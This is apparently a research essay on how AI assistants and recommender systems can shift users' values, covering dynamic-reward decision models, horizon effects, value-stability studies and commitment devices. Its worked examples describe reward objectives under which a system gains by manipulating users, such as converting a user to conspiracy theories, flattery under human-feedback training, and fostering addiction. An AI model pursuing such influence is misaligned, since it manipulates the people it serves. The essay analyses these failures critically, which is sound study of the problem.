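The usual model of a system that makes a series of choices is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. T gives the probability of each next state s′ if the system takes action a in state s, and R(s, a, s′) scores that step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a horizon of n steps. For an assistant that orders Alice's meals, the state might be what she has eaten lately and the score might be her rating of each meal.

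Under a single reward function, Alice would always rate the same meal the same way. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" θ she could be in. Their Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has five parts: the states S, the cognitive states Θ, the actions A, a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and a reward function Rθ for every θ. The transition function covers changes in both the state and the cognitive state, so a burger can change what Alice has eaten and also how she will rate the next one. A cognitive state includes moods and beliefs as well as preferences, because current methods for learning from people's feedback cannot reliably separate them.

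In this model, any θ can score any step, even one where Alice is in a different state, so the model can represent how Alice at breakfast feels about the burger she will want at midnight. A modeller could instead treat θ as part of the ordinary state and keep a single reward function, but would still have to decide whether to score the midnight burger by Alice's values at breakfast or at midnight.

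A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it earns the highest total score when Rθ scores every step. A DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. Someone then has to choose which state's scores to use.

The model's baseline is the *natural reward evolution*, the probability distribution over the person's sequence of cognitive states if the system always does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes this distribution, and an objective creates an *incentive to influence* if every policy that maximises it does so. This is broader than the everyday meaning of "incentive" because it includes side effects. For example, the objective of the assistant that weakened Alice's faith while helping her with interviews would create an incentive to influence if every equally good way of helping her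 also affected her faith.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. These are the scores his two selves give to each action:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
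| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

Ordinary Bob doesn't want to see this material even when he would be a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob wants to see it even when he would not be one. The case is normatively ambiguous because the best policy for ordinary Bob is never to show it, and the best policy for converted Bob is always to show it.

Suppose the system maximises *real-time reward*, where Bob scores each step by the values he holds at that step. He starts out with ordinary values, so he gives the first conspiracy theory −100. By the second, his values have changed, and he gives it and every later one +100.

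| Steps | Total if it always shows them | Total if it never does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |

A system that plans one or two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, and a system that plans three or more converts him. Over a hundred steps, converting him earns 9,800 and leaving him alone earns 1,000.

Ordinary Bob's score could be made to grow with the horizon, since −100 may be too small if the conversion will spoil the rest of his life. But Carroll and colleagues argue that converted Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep escalating forever, which they compare to strategic voting. Even if ordinary Bob were sincere about the larger number, the result would still depend on how his two selves set their scales, and Pettigrew's weights raise the same difficulty.

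Real-time reward can even favor influence that no version of the person wants. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once influenced, scores them at 25 and 20. They prefer inaction in both states. But over ten steps, leaving them alone earns 50, while influencing them at every step except the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185, because the influenced self scores both actions 20 points higher. An assistant could increase its reward in the same way by making Alice easier to please.

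### Derek and the poems

One remedy is *initial reward*, which scores every step by the values a person has at the start. If later changes to those values can't affect the score, the system would seem to have no reason to cause them, and it does leave ordinary Bob's values alone.

But suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values. The best policy is then to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he recovers, the system converts him again, even though he now objects. Retraining the system on his current values every so often might not end this lock-in, because if the system has kept him converted, he will ask for more conspiracy theories. Initial reward resembles Holding, except that Bob never asked to be held to his earlier values.

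Carroll and colleagues adapt a stranger case from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing to pursue it. His assistant could motivate him, but if he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

By the ambitious Derek's scores, the best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there. Once he is a poet, he scores each further step at −10, so ten more steps total −100 by his scores at the time. The best policy would be the same if he scored each step at −1,000, because initial reward doesn't include the unhappy poet's scores. Maximizing initial reward can therefore make someone's life arbitrarily bad as they experience it. The example also refutes the idea behind initial reward, that a system with nothing to gain from changing people's values will leave those values alone, because the policy that best serves Derek's ambition also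 removes it.

An assistant that maximizes real-time reward converts Bob but leaves Derek alone, while one that maximizes initial reward does the reverse, at least if Bob starts out ordinary. Carroll and colleagues consider it acceptable to leave Derek alone. Derek might well disagree, because he has wanted to write poems all his life and his assistant could have helped him start.

### Eight objectives

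In the table, R(θ, t) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step t. The person's state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t, and θₙ at the end.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Position it most resembles | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t) | Tracking | Converts Bob, whose later scores make up for the first loss |
| Final reward | Σₜ R(θₙ, t) | Tracking, in hindsight | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
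| Initial reward | Σₜ R(θ₀, t) | Holding, without a request | Keeps a converted Bob converted and makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σθ p₀(θ, t) × R(θ, t), where p₀ is the chance of being in θ at step t if the system does nothing | Resisting, by not counting induced changes | Still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ R(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged | Resisting, by not causing changes | Often permits little but inaction, and rules out welcome influence |
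| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t) for the current step only | Tracking, without foresight | Pushes Derek into poetry and serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ R(θᵖ, t) for one chosen state θᵖ | Depends on who chooses θᵖ | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still push the person away from θᵖ |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: every θ must score the policy at least as high as inaction | Weighing, with a veto for every self | Often permits only inaction |

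A system that maximizes final reward converts Bob in a single step because only his last self's score counts. If the system shows him a conspiracy theory, he ends up converted and scores that at 100. If it does nothing, he ends up ordinary and scores that at 10.

Natural shifts reward fails with Derek because the system counts only the values he would have had without the assistant. He would have remained ambitious, and those values favor a life of poetry. Any version of Resisting that disregards induced changes but doesn't prevent them has this problem.

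Developers already use methods that resemble several of these objectives. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Many chatbots learn from people who compare finished answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final reward, because people judge an answer after it may have persuaded or flattered them. But if a whole turn of conversation counts as one step, instead of a word or part of a word, the same training looks more like myopic reward. Carroll and colleagues describe these comparisons as informal and dependent on simplifying assumptions.

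### Long and short horizons

The system that plans two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, so developers might hope to prevent influence by keeping the horizon short. Carroll and colleagues prove a limit to this protection for a finite process with no randomness and two cognitive states, in which the person starts in the first state and can never return to it after entering the second. If some policy earns a higher average score per step after the person enters the second state than any policy can earn by keeping them in the first, then beyond some horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward will influence the person.

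The proof works because the loss from the change is fixed while the gain keeps growing. If the loss totals C and the average gain is g per step, influencing the user scores higher over n steps once g × n is greater than C. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he can recover, but the arithmetic is the same. Always showing him conspiracy theories scores 100n − 200 and never doing so scores 10n, so showing them scores higher from three steps onward, when 90n first exceeds 200.

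Short horizons have a different problem, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate with clickbait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader scores clickbait at 3 and ordinary news at 2. After her first clickbait article she is permanently disillusioned, and scores news at 1 and clickbait at 0. A system that plans one step ahead serves her clickbait. Over ten steps, starting with clickbait and then serving news earns 3 + 9 = 12, while serving only news earns 20. A system that plans all ten steps ahead therefore serves news until the last step, when it can earn slightly more with clickbait because there are no later scores to lower. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

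Lengthening the planning horizon can also replace one bad influence with another. A system that plans further ahead might stop using clickbait but learn to increase its reward by making people addicted, which takes more steps. It also isn't always obvious how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a recommender picks the video with the longest predicted viewing session, and its developers keep retraining it on the resulting sessions. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, its choices gradually approach those of a system that plans over the whole session.

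### A veto for every self

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight objectives. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it scores at least as high as inaction under every cognitive state the person could reach. From such policies, the system picks one for which no alternative scores higher for one of these selves without scoring lower for another. ParetoUD never compares one self's scores with another's, so it needs neither a common scale nor Pettigrew's weights.

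The rule works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst, so the system can encourage either one. It can't push Bob toward conspiracy theories or Derek into poetry, because ordinary Bob and the unhappy poet Derek would become each have a veto.

Inaction always passes the test, because the test compares each option with inaction, and often no other option passes. Suppose Alice's assistant could remind her about her diet. An Alice who has stopped caring about her health would score the reminders below silence. That possible Alice is enough to rule them out, even if the real Alice wants them and never stops caring. The rule counts the preferences of every self the system *could* produce, including those that only a badly behaved system would. Kanwal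 and Tran expect that ParetoUD would often select inaction in real situations. They conclude that an objective needs a further standard for judging how preferences change, which they intend their own criteria to supply.

It isn't always clear what counts as inaction, either. Suppose Alice's assistant already sends a tenth of her income to the church. If "doing nothing" means letting the payments continue, the devout Alice can veto cancelling them. If it means what would happen if she had no assistant to make them, the Alice who has lost her faith can veto the payments. Carroll and colleagues face a small version of this problem in the clickbait example, where they treat serving ordinary news as doing nothing and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

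### The same scores, opposite verdicts

A ninth objective might do better than these eight, but Carroll and colleagues have an argument that would apply to it too. Their example is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to work out, which would give her energy. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Energised Diana scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

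These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would still want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. A formula that uses only the scores and the way cognitive states change must treat the two cases alike, so if both judgments are right, no such formula can produce both.

One reply is that the description leaves too much out. Conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly good for people, and a system with this information could tell the cases apart. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that developers could include everything relevant. They are also unsure about Diana, who may have good reason to want some peace. The reply seems to deal with these two cases, but it does so by adding a judgment that false beliefs count against an influence and better health counts in its favor.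 Neither Bob's scores nor Diana's contain that judgment, so the reply moves towards the standard of good assistance that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose.

### What the model leaves out

None of this proves that a good objective is impossible. The examples have at most a handful of states, and Carroll and colleagues built them to show that each objective can fail, not how often it would fail with real users. They also say privileged reward would be fine if somebody picked the right cognitive state to privilege.

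The model assumes that the system knows every reward function and how people move between them. In practice, developers would have to learn this from data. Carroll and colleagues sketch a method that pools feedback from people in the same cognitive state, assuming they would also change in the same ways. Even identifying one person's state may be hard. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people completed at least three sessions in which they decided which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. A system could treat each reversal as a move to a new θ, though many were probably noise. Models that predicted people's choices had error rates 5 to 16% higher for participants whose answers and apparent reasoning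 were unstable than for stable participants.

Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming the system knows everything strengthens their conclusion, because the problem of whose scores to use remains even then. They are right, but their argument doesn't show how much of the trouble with real assistants comes from this problem and how much comes from misreading people.

The model also can't directly express meta-preferences, such as Alice's objection to subliminal messages, because each Rθ scores what happens at a step, not the move from one θ to another. Kanwal and Tran's five criteria are meant to fill this gap. Their extension of the DR-MDP also separates the user's beliefs from her preferences, and the system's actions from the way its designers have it present information. With these distinctions, a model could distinguish between Alice ordering burgers because the assistant misinformed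 her and Alice ordering them because she cares less about her health. It could also help show whether the fault lay in what the system learned to do or in its design. But someone would still have to measure all these things in real people.

### When a whole population changes

Carroll and colleagues model one person at a time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by three researchers at Google DeepMind, examines what happens if everyone has an assistant that learns from their past values while their society's norms change. In most of its simulations, each of 1,000 users has values represented by 60 numbers. These values drift a little at random and move towards those of the user's social contacts and towards an "environment", the set of values that would serve users best in current conditions. The environment changes gradually or in sudden jumps.

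For one user with values V, an assistant with a picture M of those values, and an environment E, the core of the model is two equations:

Rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

Rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

As before, α is the strength of the assistant's pull and λ is its speed of updating. The new term, w, is how fast the user adapts to the environment. If the environment moves at a steady speed v, the user eventually lags behind it by (v/w) × (1 + α/λ). Without an assistant, the lag would be v/w. The assistant doubles that lag at the simulations' default settings, where α and λ are both 0.1, and makes it nine times as large if α is 0.4 and λ is 0.05. In this model, a stronger pull always increases the lag, but fast updating can offset much of the increase.

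The same is true after a sudden jump in norms. By these equations, if w is 0.05, a user without an assistant closes half the gap in about 14 steps. With an assistant whose α is 0.4, this takes about 118 steps if λ is 0.05 but only about 25 if λ is 0.5. In the full simulations, recovery times likewise rise sharply when α is above 0.25 and λ is below 0.1. For a single user, this lock-in is long but not permanent, because the user and the assistant both eventually catch up with the environment once it stops moving.

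Users may not notice the delay. In the simulations, they rely on their assistant less when its picture of them no longer fits, but not when both have fallen behind together. After one extreme jump, users with an α of 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily, while those with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly. Sycophancy would make this worse by hiding how outdated the assistant's picture had become.

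Slow assistants could also hold back society. In one version of the model, the environment moves towards the population's average values, as laws and institutions might. If it moves at the same rate as people adapt to it, change happens at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. Adding assistants with equal α and λ lowers that fraction from a half to a third.

The simplest remedy is to update faster, but according to the paper, rapid adjustment may make a system swing back and forth. The paper also proposes that the assistant reduce its influence whenever the user falls behind the environment. This works only if the assistant also updates its picture faster at those times. Otherwise, the outdated picture will pull the user back once the assistant's influence increases again. The assistant must also know at least roughly where the environment is, but if it knew which values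 would serve Alice best, most of the problem would already be solved.

The model assumes that people benefit from changing with their environment, so it counts every lag as a loss. It would count anything that slowed Alice's loss of faith after a move to a secular city as a failure, along with anything that slowed her return to the church after a move to a devout one. The paper acknowledges that the model can't distinguish helpful change from harmful change, and that an attachment to older values might protect people if a society began to abandon human rights.

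## Whether the earlier or the later self is the better judge

Carroll and colleagues' model takes as given how a person's values change. Psychologists have measured how much values change over the years, and economists have tested what happens when people try to bind themselves. This research can't show whose values are right, but it bears on the first disagreement between Tracking and Holding, because it helps show how much Alice at thirty could have known about Alice at forty and whether rules like her diet rule tend to work.

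### How much values change over the years

Most of this research uses a scheme from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as conformity and security, tend to go together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. One axis contrasts openness to change with conservation, which covers tradition, conformity and security. The other contrasts self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, with concern for other people and the wider world. At thirty, Alice would probably have ranked tradition near the top. By forty it would have dropped a long way, and achievement might have risen.

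Researchers describe the stability of values in two main ways. One is the average change in how important a value is to a group. The other is rank-order stability, the correlation between how people rank relative to each other at two times. It is 1 if everybody keeps their place, and 0 if people's earlier positions are no guide to their later ones. If as many people became religious as lost their faith, the average importance of tradition would stay the same while the rank order changed a great deal.

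*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. Average change was small and mostly occurred in the youngest generation, who were about 21 at the start. They came to care more about security and less about excitement. The average importance of achievement, conformity and pleasure did not change in any generation. Rank-order stability was about .53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and .44 over the full 12 years.

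The 12-year correlation of .44 understates how stable people's values are, because people do not answer a questionnaire the same way twice, even when their values have not changed. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites earlier studies that found a correlation of .75 after only six weeks, when few people's values can have changed much. If this noise alone would have lowered the Dutch correlations to .75, the correlation between people's underlying values 12 years apart would be about .44/.75, or .59. If noise explains the whole drop to .53 between neighbouring surveys, it would be about .44/.53, or .83. These estimates are rough, because the studies used different questionnaires, but they suggest that people's values at thirty are a fair guide to their values at forty-two, with many exceptions.

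Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked nine values in 2008 and in 2020. The average correlation between a person's two rankings was .61, but for a quarter of people it was .47 or lower, and at least one person almost exactly reversed their ranking. The study did not measure tradition, the value closest to Alice's faith. It also included only people who answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of those who answered the first, and they may have had steadier lives than those who dropped out. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used the same Dutch panel but kept many of the people who had missed surveys, which gave them 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70. They also found that values keep changing after 25, with larger changes in younger adults.

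A change from one survey to the next is often not the start of a trend. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, which analyses two long-running German surveys, includes 242 peace activists and sympathisers whose average age rose from 28 to 46 over 18 years. Around 45% of the variation in their scores was within individuals rather than between them. The paper concludes that values do not stay fixed in adulthood, but differences in people's steady trends explained only about 3% to 5% of the variation. Much of the remaining within-person variation must have been ups and downs, including measurement error. If an assistant revised its picture of a user every time one of these scores fell, it would often have to change it back.

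People's most important values fluctuate less than their other values. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024), 2,875 Australian adults ranked their values twice, two years apart. The average correlation between the two times was .55, but for most values it was higher among people who considered the value more important. For tradition, it was .37 around the 20th percentile of importance and .90 around the 80th. Security and caring for others did not show this pattern.

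This seems to favour Holding, since someone as devout as Alice was at thirty would very probably still be devout at thirty-two. But it also means an assistant has little reason to dismiss a large and lasting drop in one of her most important values as noise. Such drops are rare, and when one happens, something has usually changed. Lake and colleagues mention emigration and other life-changing events as occasions when adults' values change, and Alice moved to another city and married outside her faith.

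### Thirteen weeks of changing preferences

The Dutch and German surveys were years apart, so they show little about what happens in between. The human dataset released with *HorizonBench* has much shorter gaps and contains 83,024 ratings. Every two weeks for 13 weeks, 160 people rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, from kinds of food to making sacrifices to help others. In each survey, they also named something new they meant to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences that it could change. Two weeks later, they rated the same six again.

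The finding that 17.5% of events were followed by large shifts depends on what counts as large. *HorizonBench* counted an event if two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points.

| Smallest move that counts | Share of events followed by a shift |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

Some of these ratings would have changed even without the events. The 17.5% is based on 470 events that took place, with no comparison to fortnights in which nothing happened, so it does not show how often the events *caused* the shifts. The participants were also an unusual group. All but one were under 40, most were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training.

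Participants also forecast their own ratings for every remaining survey, up to 12 weeks ahead. These forecasts could test for projection bias, people's tendency to expect their future tastes to be more like their present ones than they turn out to be. If participants have this bias, their forecasts should change less over time than their actual ratings do. *HorizonBench* offers the forecasts to other researchers for this purpose but does not score them, so there is no figure yet for how accurate they were.

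We could learn little about Alice's promise even from an excellent score. The ten years between her two instructions are forty times as long as the study, which allowed only two weeks for each event to have an effect. Multiplying the fortnightly rate up to ten years would also be a mistake, because somebody who goes off crowded restaurants after a bad evening may like them again by the summer, while people who lose their faith often do so too gradually for any two surveys a fortnight apart to detect. The dataset is most useful for the changes an assistant will meet most often, when a user's tastes shift after a new job or a holiday and may later shift back.

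### Whether people see it coming

Alice told the assistant to hold her to the donations if she ever tried to stop, so she knew that she might change. How likely she thought this was still matters, because a promise for life seems to carry little risk to somebody nearly sure she will never want to break it. If, to use invented numbers, she put her chance of losing her faith by forty at 5% when it was 20% for people like her, she underestimated the expected harm of being bound by a factor of four.

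Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people generally make this kind of mistake. They studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through the website of a French television show. In the study of values, 2,717 people rated ten of Schwartz's values as they saw them now. Half then rated them as they would have ten years earlier, and half as they expected to in ten years. The researchers compared predictions and memories of the same decade of life and found, for example, that thirty-year-olds expected less change by forty than forty-year-olds remembered since thirty. The gap was smaller among older people but remained among those over fifty.

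Perhaps the forty-year-olds exaggerated how much they had changed. To check this for personality, Quoidbach and colleagues used a separate study that had tested 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two tests was .52 (a higher number means less change). In their own sample, agreement between present and remembered personalities was almost the same, .51, but agreement between present and predicted personalities was .65. People seemed to remember about the right amount of personality change and to predict too little, but the researchers had no such check for values.

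In a final experiment with 170 people, some said they would pay an average of $129 for a concert in ten years' time by their current favourite band, while others said they would pay an average of only $80 for a concert in the coming week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

Jarrett (2013), writing for the British Psychological Society, pointed out that the study's researchers never followed anybody up to compare their predictions with what happened to them. Berreby reports a statistical objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose that each of a person's five favourite things, such as food and music, has a 40% chance of changing within ten years. The best prediction for each is that it will stay the same, yet on average two of the five will change, and the chance that at least one does is 92%. Somebody who answers "the same" five times has therefore made no mistake,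 and may fully expect some of them to change.

This objection also weakens the comparison between .65 and .52. If people expect to change but do not know in which direction, their best guess for each trait is close to where they are now, so even ideal predictions would show less change than really occurs. Quoidbach and colleagues partly avoided this problem in a follow-up study by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" or thought they would. The gap remained, though this time the measure of past change relied entirely on people's memories. Ellenberg's objection also doesn't easily explain the concert prices, because people who are unsure what they will like in ten years should offer less, not more, although the prices they named were hypothetical.

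A different criticism is that people may expect little change because they know something about growing older. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022) found that adults under 40 thought they had become more open and outgoing over the past ten years but did not expect to become more so over the next ten. Long-term studies find roughly the same pattern, which is a good reason not to call every difference between remembered and expected change an illusion. But this does not explain Quoidbach and colleagues' main result, because their thirty-year-olds and forty-year-olds were describing the same ten years of life. The effect may not be universal, since *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* (2019) reports that the gap between remembered and expected change varies between cultures.

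More recent work at least measures actual change by following people over time. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), 887 Americans rated how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. They thought personality traits change less than almost anything else on the list. But in eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries, average personality changed about as much as characteristics like income, self-esteem and life satisfaction, and often more. The Americans were judging people in general, though, and may see their own lives differently. The study is also about personality rather than values.

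People probably do underestimate how much they will change, but the evidence is better for personality than for values, and nobody has shown how large the error is for something like religious faith. That is still reason for an assistant to be wary of a promise meant to last for life. It is also reason to doubt Alice at forty, who may be just as sure that *she* has finished changing. She can restart her donations next year, so believing her carries little risk. If she asked for help giving up her medical licence, the assistant would have more reason to mention that she might want it back.

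### What happens when people bind themselves

Economists have run randomised trials to test whether people can usefully bind themselves for shorter periods. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered some customers a savings account called SEED. Customers could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, and the account paid no more interest than an ordinary one. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered Filipino smokers a contract called CARES. Smokers who signed it paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test. If they failed, the money went to charity.

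Two later trials tested other kinds of commitment, one milder and one more demanding. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song gave some of about 2,000 American smartphone users an app that let them limit their daily time on other apps. Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) describes another savings account in the Philippines, whose customers promised to pay in regular instalments and chose their own penalty for defaulting.

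| Commitment | Share of those offered it who took it up | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SEED savings account | 28% | After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among people offered the account than in the control group |
| CARES smoking contract | 11% | People offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test at six months, and a surprise test at twelve months showed a similar effect |
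| Phone limits | Most | Time on the main apps studied fell by about 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks |
| Savings by instalment | About a quarter | Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted |

The SEED and CARES effects are averages over everyone who received the offer, including the many who declined it. If the CARES offer made no difference to smokers who declined, it raised the pass rate among the 11 percent who signed by about 27 percentage points (3/0.11). That is a large effect for a contract that costs a successful quitter nothing, but most of the smokers who signed still failed the test and lost their money.

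These results give Holding limited support. Some people know that they will be tempted and want help, and the help can work. In the SEED trial, women whose answers to questions about money showed present bias were especially likely to open an account, as we would expect if they foresaw their own temptation. But most people turned down the stricter contracts. An assistant therefore cannot assume that users who say they want to save money or stop smoking also want the assistant to stop them from spending or smoking.

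The phone limits are the closest to what Alice's assistant could offer. Users set their own limits, and any change took effect only the next day. When users reached a limit, the researchers let some get more time, either at once or after a wait of up to 20 minutes, and gave others no more that day. Most people used the limits without being paid to, which suggests they minded this sort of commitment much less than putting their savings at risk.

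Another finding in *Digital Addiction* is less favorable to Holding. The researchers paid some participants to use certain apps less for three weeks, and the participants kept using them less after the payments stopped. Temporary restraint had changed their habits. If Alice's assistant declines to order burgers for three months, she may end up wanting fewer of them. That change would be induced, though probably legitimate because she asked for it. But the assistant should not take her contentment as proof that the rule was a good idea, for the same reason that her satisfaction with her new career did not show that the assistant's flattery had been good for her.

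A commitment can leave people worse off. In John's trial, customers who defaulted paid a penalty and still failed to keep to their savings plan. John attributes this to many of them choosing penalties too small to change their behaviour. People who best understood their own lack of self-control were less likely to sign up, and less likely to default if they did. Those who only half understood it chose a weak commitment and then broke it. This is a problem for any system that lets users design their own restraints, because the users who most need a strong one may be the least able to recognise that they do.

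An assistant can avoid the worst of this by not using penalties. If it declines to order a burger and Alice phones the restaurant, the rule has failed, but she has lost almost nothing. If it charged her twenty dollars for every lapse, she could lose a lot of money and still eat the same way. The assistant could also start with a two-week trial and suggest dropping the rule if she keeps getting around it.

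The longest of these commitments lasted only months, or until people reached a savings goal, and each concerned something many people struggle with from day to day. Nobody agreed to save for a purpose they might come to reject. Savings balances and nicotine tests also don't show which self was right. Bratman's test is whether people are later glad they kept to their plan, and that needs a different kind of evidence. An assistant could collect some of it by asking Alice the next morning whether she was glad it had refused.

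### Directives for episodes of illness

People with bipolar disorder can have much more at stake when they bind themselves. During a severe episode, someone may spend their savings or wreck a marriage while refusing treatment they would accept at any other time. In a self-binding directive, a patient tells doctors in advance to overrule that refusal. The Netherlands has provided for such directives in law since 2008 and updated its rules in 2020.

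Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people on the mailing list of the charity Bipolar UK. Of the 565 people with the condition who explained their views, 82% favoured self-binding directives, and most of these said it was because their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Some of the 12% who opposed the directives said that their thinking during an episode was valid, or that the directives could violate their human rights. The rest were undecided and worried mostly about how the directives would work in practice.

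This is much more support than the savings and smoking contracts attracted, though expressing approval of a directive is easier than signing one. The respondents also had better reasons to bind themselves than Alice had when she promised the donations. Many knew from experience that an episode ends and that they would probably agree with their directive again afterwards, whereas Alice, ten years after her promise, shows no sign of regaining her faith.

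The survey is limited as evidence for the earlier self because most people presumably answered it while they were fairly well, so it mainly records what the self who writes the directive thinks of the self who will have to live under it. People who have been treated compulsorily under their own directive can say more. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed Dutch patients and professionals with experience of legally enforceable directives, and noted how little research there is on the views of those involved. In Germany, Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, relied on 17 interviews with patients, relatives and professionals, and a discussion among five researchers. Studies like these can reveal problems that a survey would miss, but they cannot show whether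 people with directives do better than similar people without them.

An assistant also lacks some of the safeguards that make the directives defensible. Somebody has to decide that a patient is in the kind of episode the directive describes. Doctors can examine the patient and talk to the family, but an assistant may have only a few messages to go on. If a user with bipolar disorder asks it to freeze their large transfers whenever they seem manic, it could reasonably agree to delay a transfer for a day and alert a person the user has named. It should not decide alone that the user is ill and withhold their money for a month.

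### Temptation within days and change over years

The evidence favours the earlier self when the conflict comes and goes within days. At breakfast, Alice can predict fairly well from experience what she will want at midnight and what she will think of it the next day. If she has asked the assistant to hold her to her diet, it should do so, as long as she can cancel with a day's notice. If she has not asked, it has a reason to order the burger and express any doubts briefly, because few people took up the stricter contracts.

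When the two selves are years apart, the evidence favours the later one, though mostly because the earlier one is a poor judge. Alice at thirty probably underestimated how much she would change, and the trials that support self-binding do not cover promises like hers. Her loss of faith has also lasted far too long to be one of the ups and downs in the German data. The assistant should follow her current values and cancel the donations, whether or not she has become wiser.

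Changes over a few weeks or months are the hardest to judge, because a real change can look just like a bad patch. Suppose Alice, after three miserable weeks on a new ward, tells the assistant she is finished with medicine and asks it to write her resignation letter. Three weeks is too long for a craving, but the *HorizonBench* data don't show whether such a shift would last. The assistant should write the letter, because the decision is hers and she never asked it to hold her to her career. It could also find out whether her hospital would give her a few months' unpaid leave, and ask whether she would like to try that before sending the letter.

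## What recommender systems show about feedback between a system and its users' tastes

People's tastes and values change on their own, but an assistant adds a feedback loop. It learns from what Alice chooses, and its suggestions influence what she chooses next. The best-studied systems with this kind of loop are recommender systems, which select the videos, posts or products that a person sees. In simulations, they often push people's tastes to extremes, but trials with real users have mostly found small effects or none.

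### How a slight leaning grows

A recommender system shows a user some items, takes her clicks as evidence of what she likes, and shows her more of the same. It then learns from her responses to those items too. If seeing them has changed her tastes, the new data partly record the system's own influence. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2021) call this "preference pollution" in the title of their paper, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*.

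Suppose Alice uses an app that shows her ten cooking videos a day. She starts with a 52% chance of watching a burger video and a 48% chance of watching a salad video. Suppose also that each burger video she watches raises her chance of watching the next one by one percentage point, and each one she skips lowers it by one point. Salad videos work the same way. If the app shows her ten burger videos, she watches 5.2 of them on average and skips 4.8, so her chance rises by 0.4 points to 52.4%. If the app keeps showing her ten burger videos a day, each day's rise is slightly larger because she watches slightly more of them, and the gap between her chance and 50% grows by a fifth each day.

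| Alice's chance of watching a burger video | Feed of five burger and five salad videos a day | Feed of ten burger videos a day |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 52% | 52% |
| After 5 days | 53% | 55% |
| After 10 days | 55% | 62% |
| After 15 days | 58% | 81% |

An app that shows more of whatever she watches most would tend to settle on burgers. After fifteen days, its records would show that she watches four of every five burger videos. The app would have strengthened a slight taste for burgers, but its designers might think they had discovered a strong one. The balanced feed also strengthens her taste, but more slowly. These figures are averages. In the all-burger feed, chance alone would typically shift her taste by about three points a day, so a few early skips could easily turn her against burgers.

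### What the models assume about people

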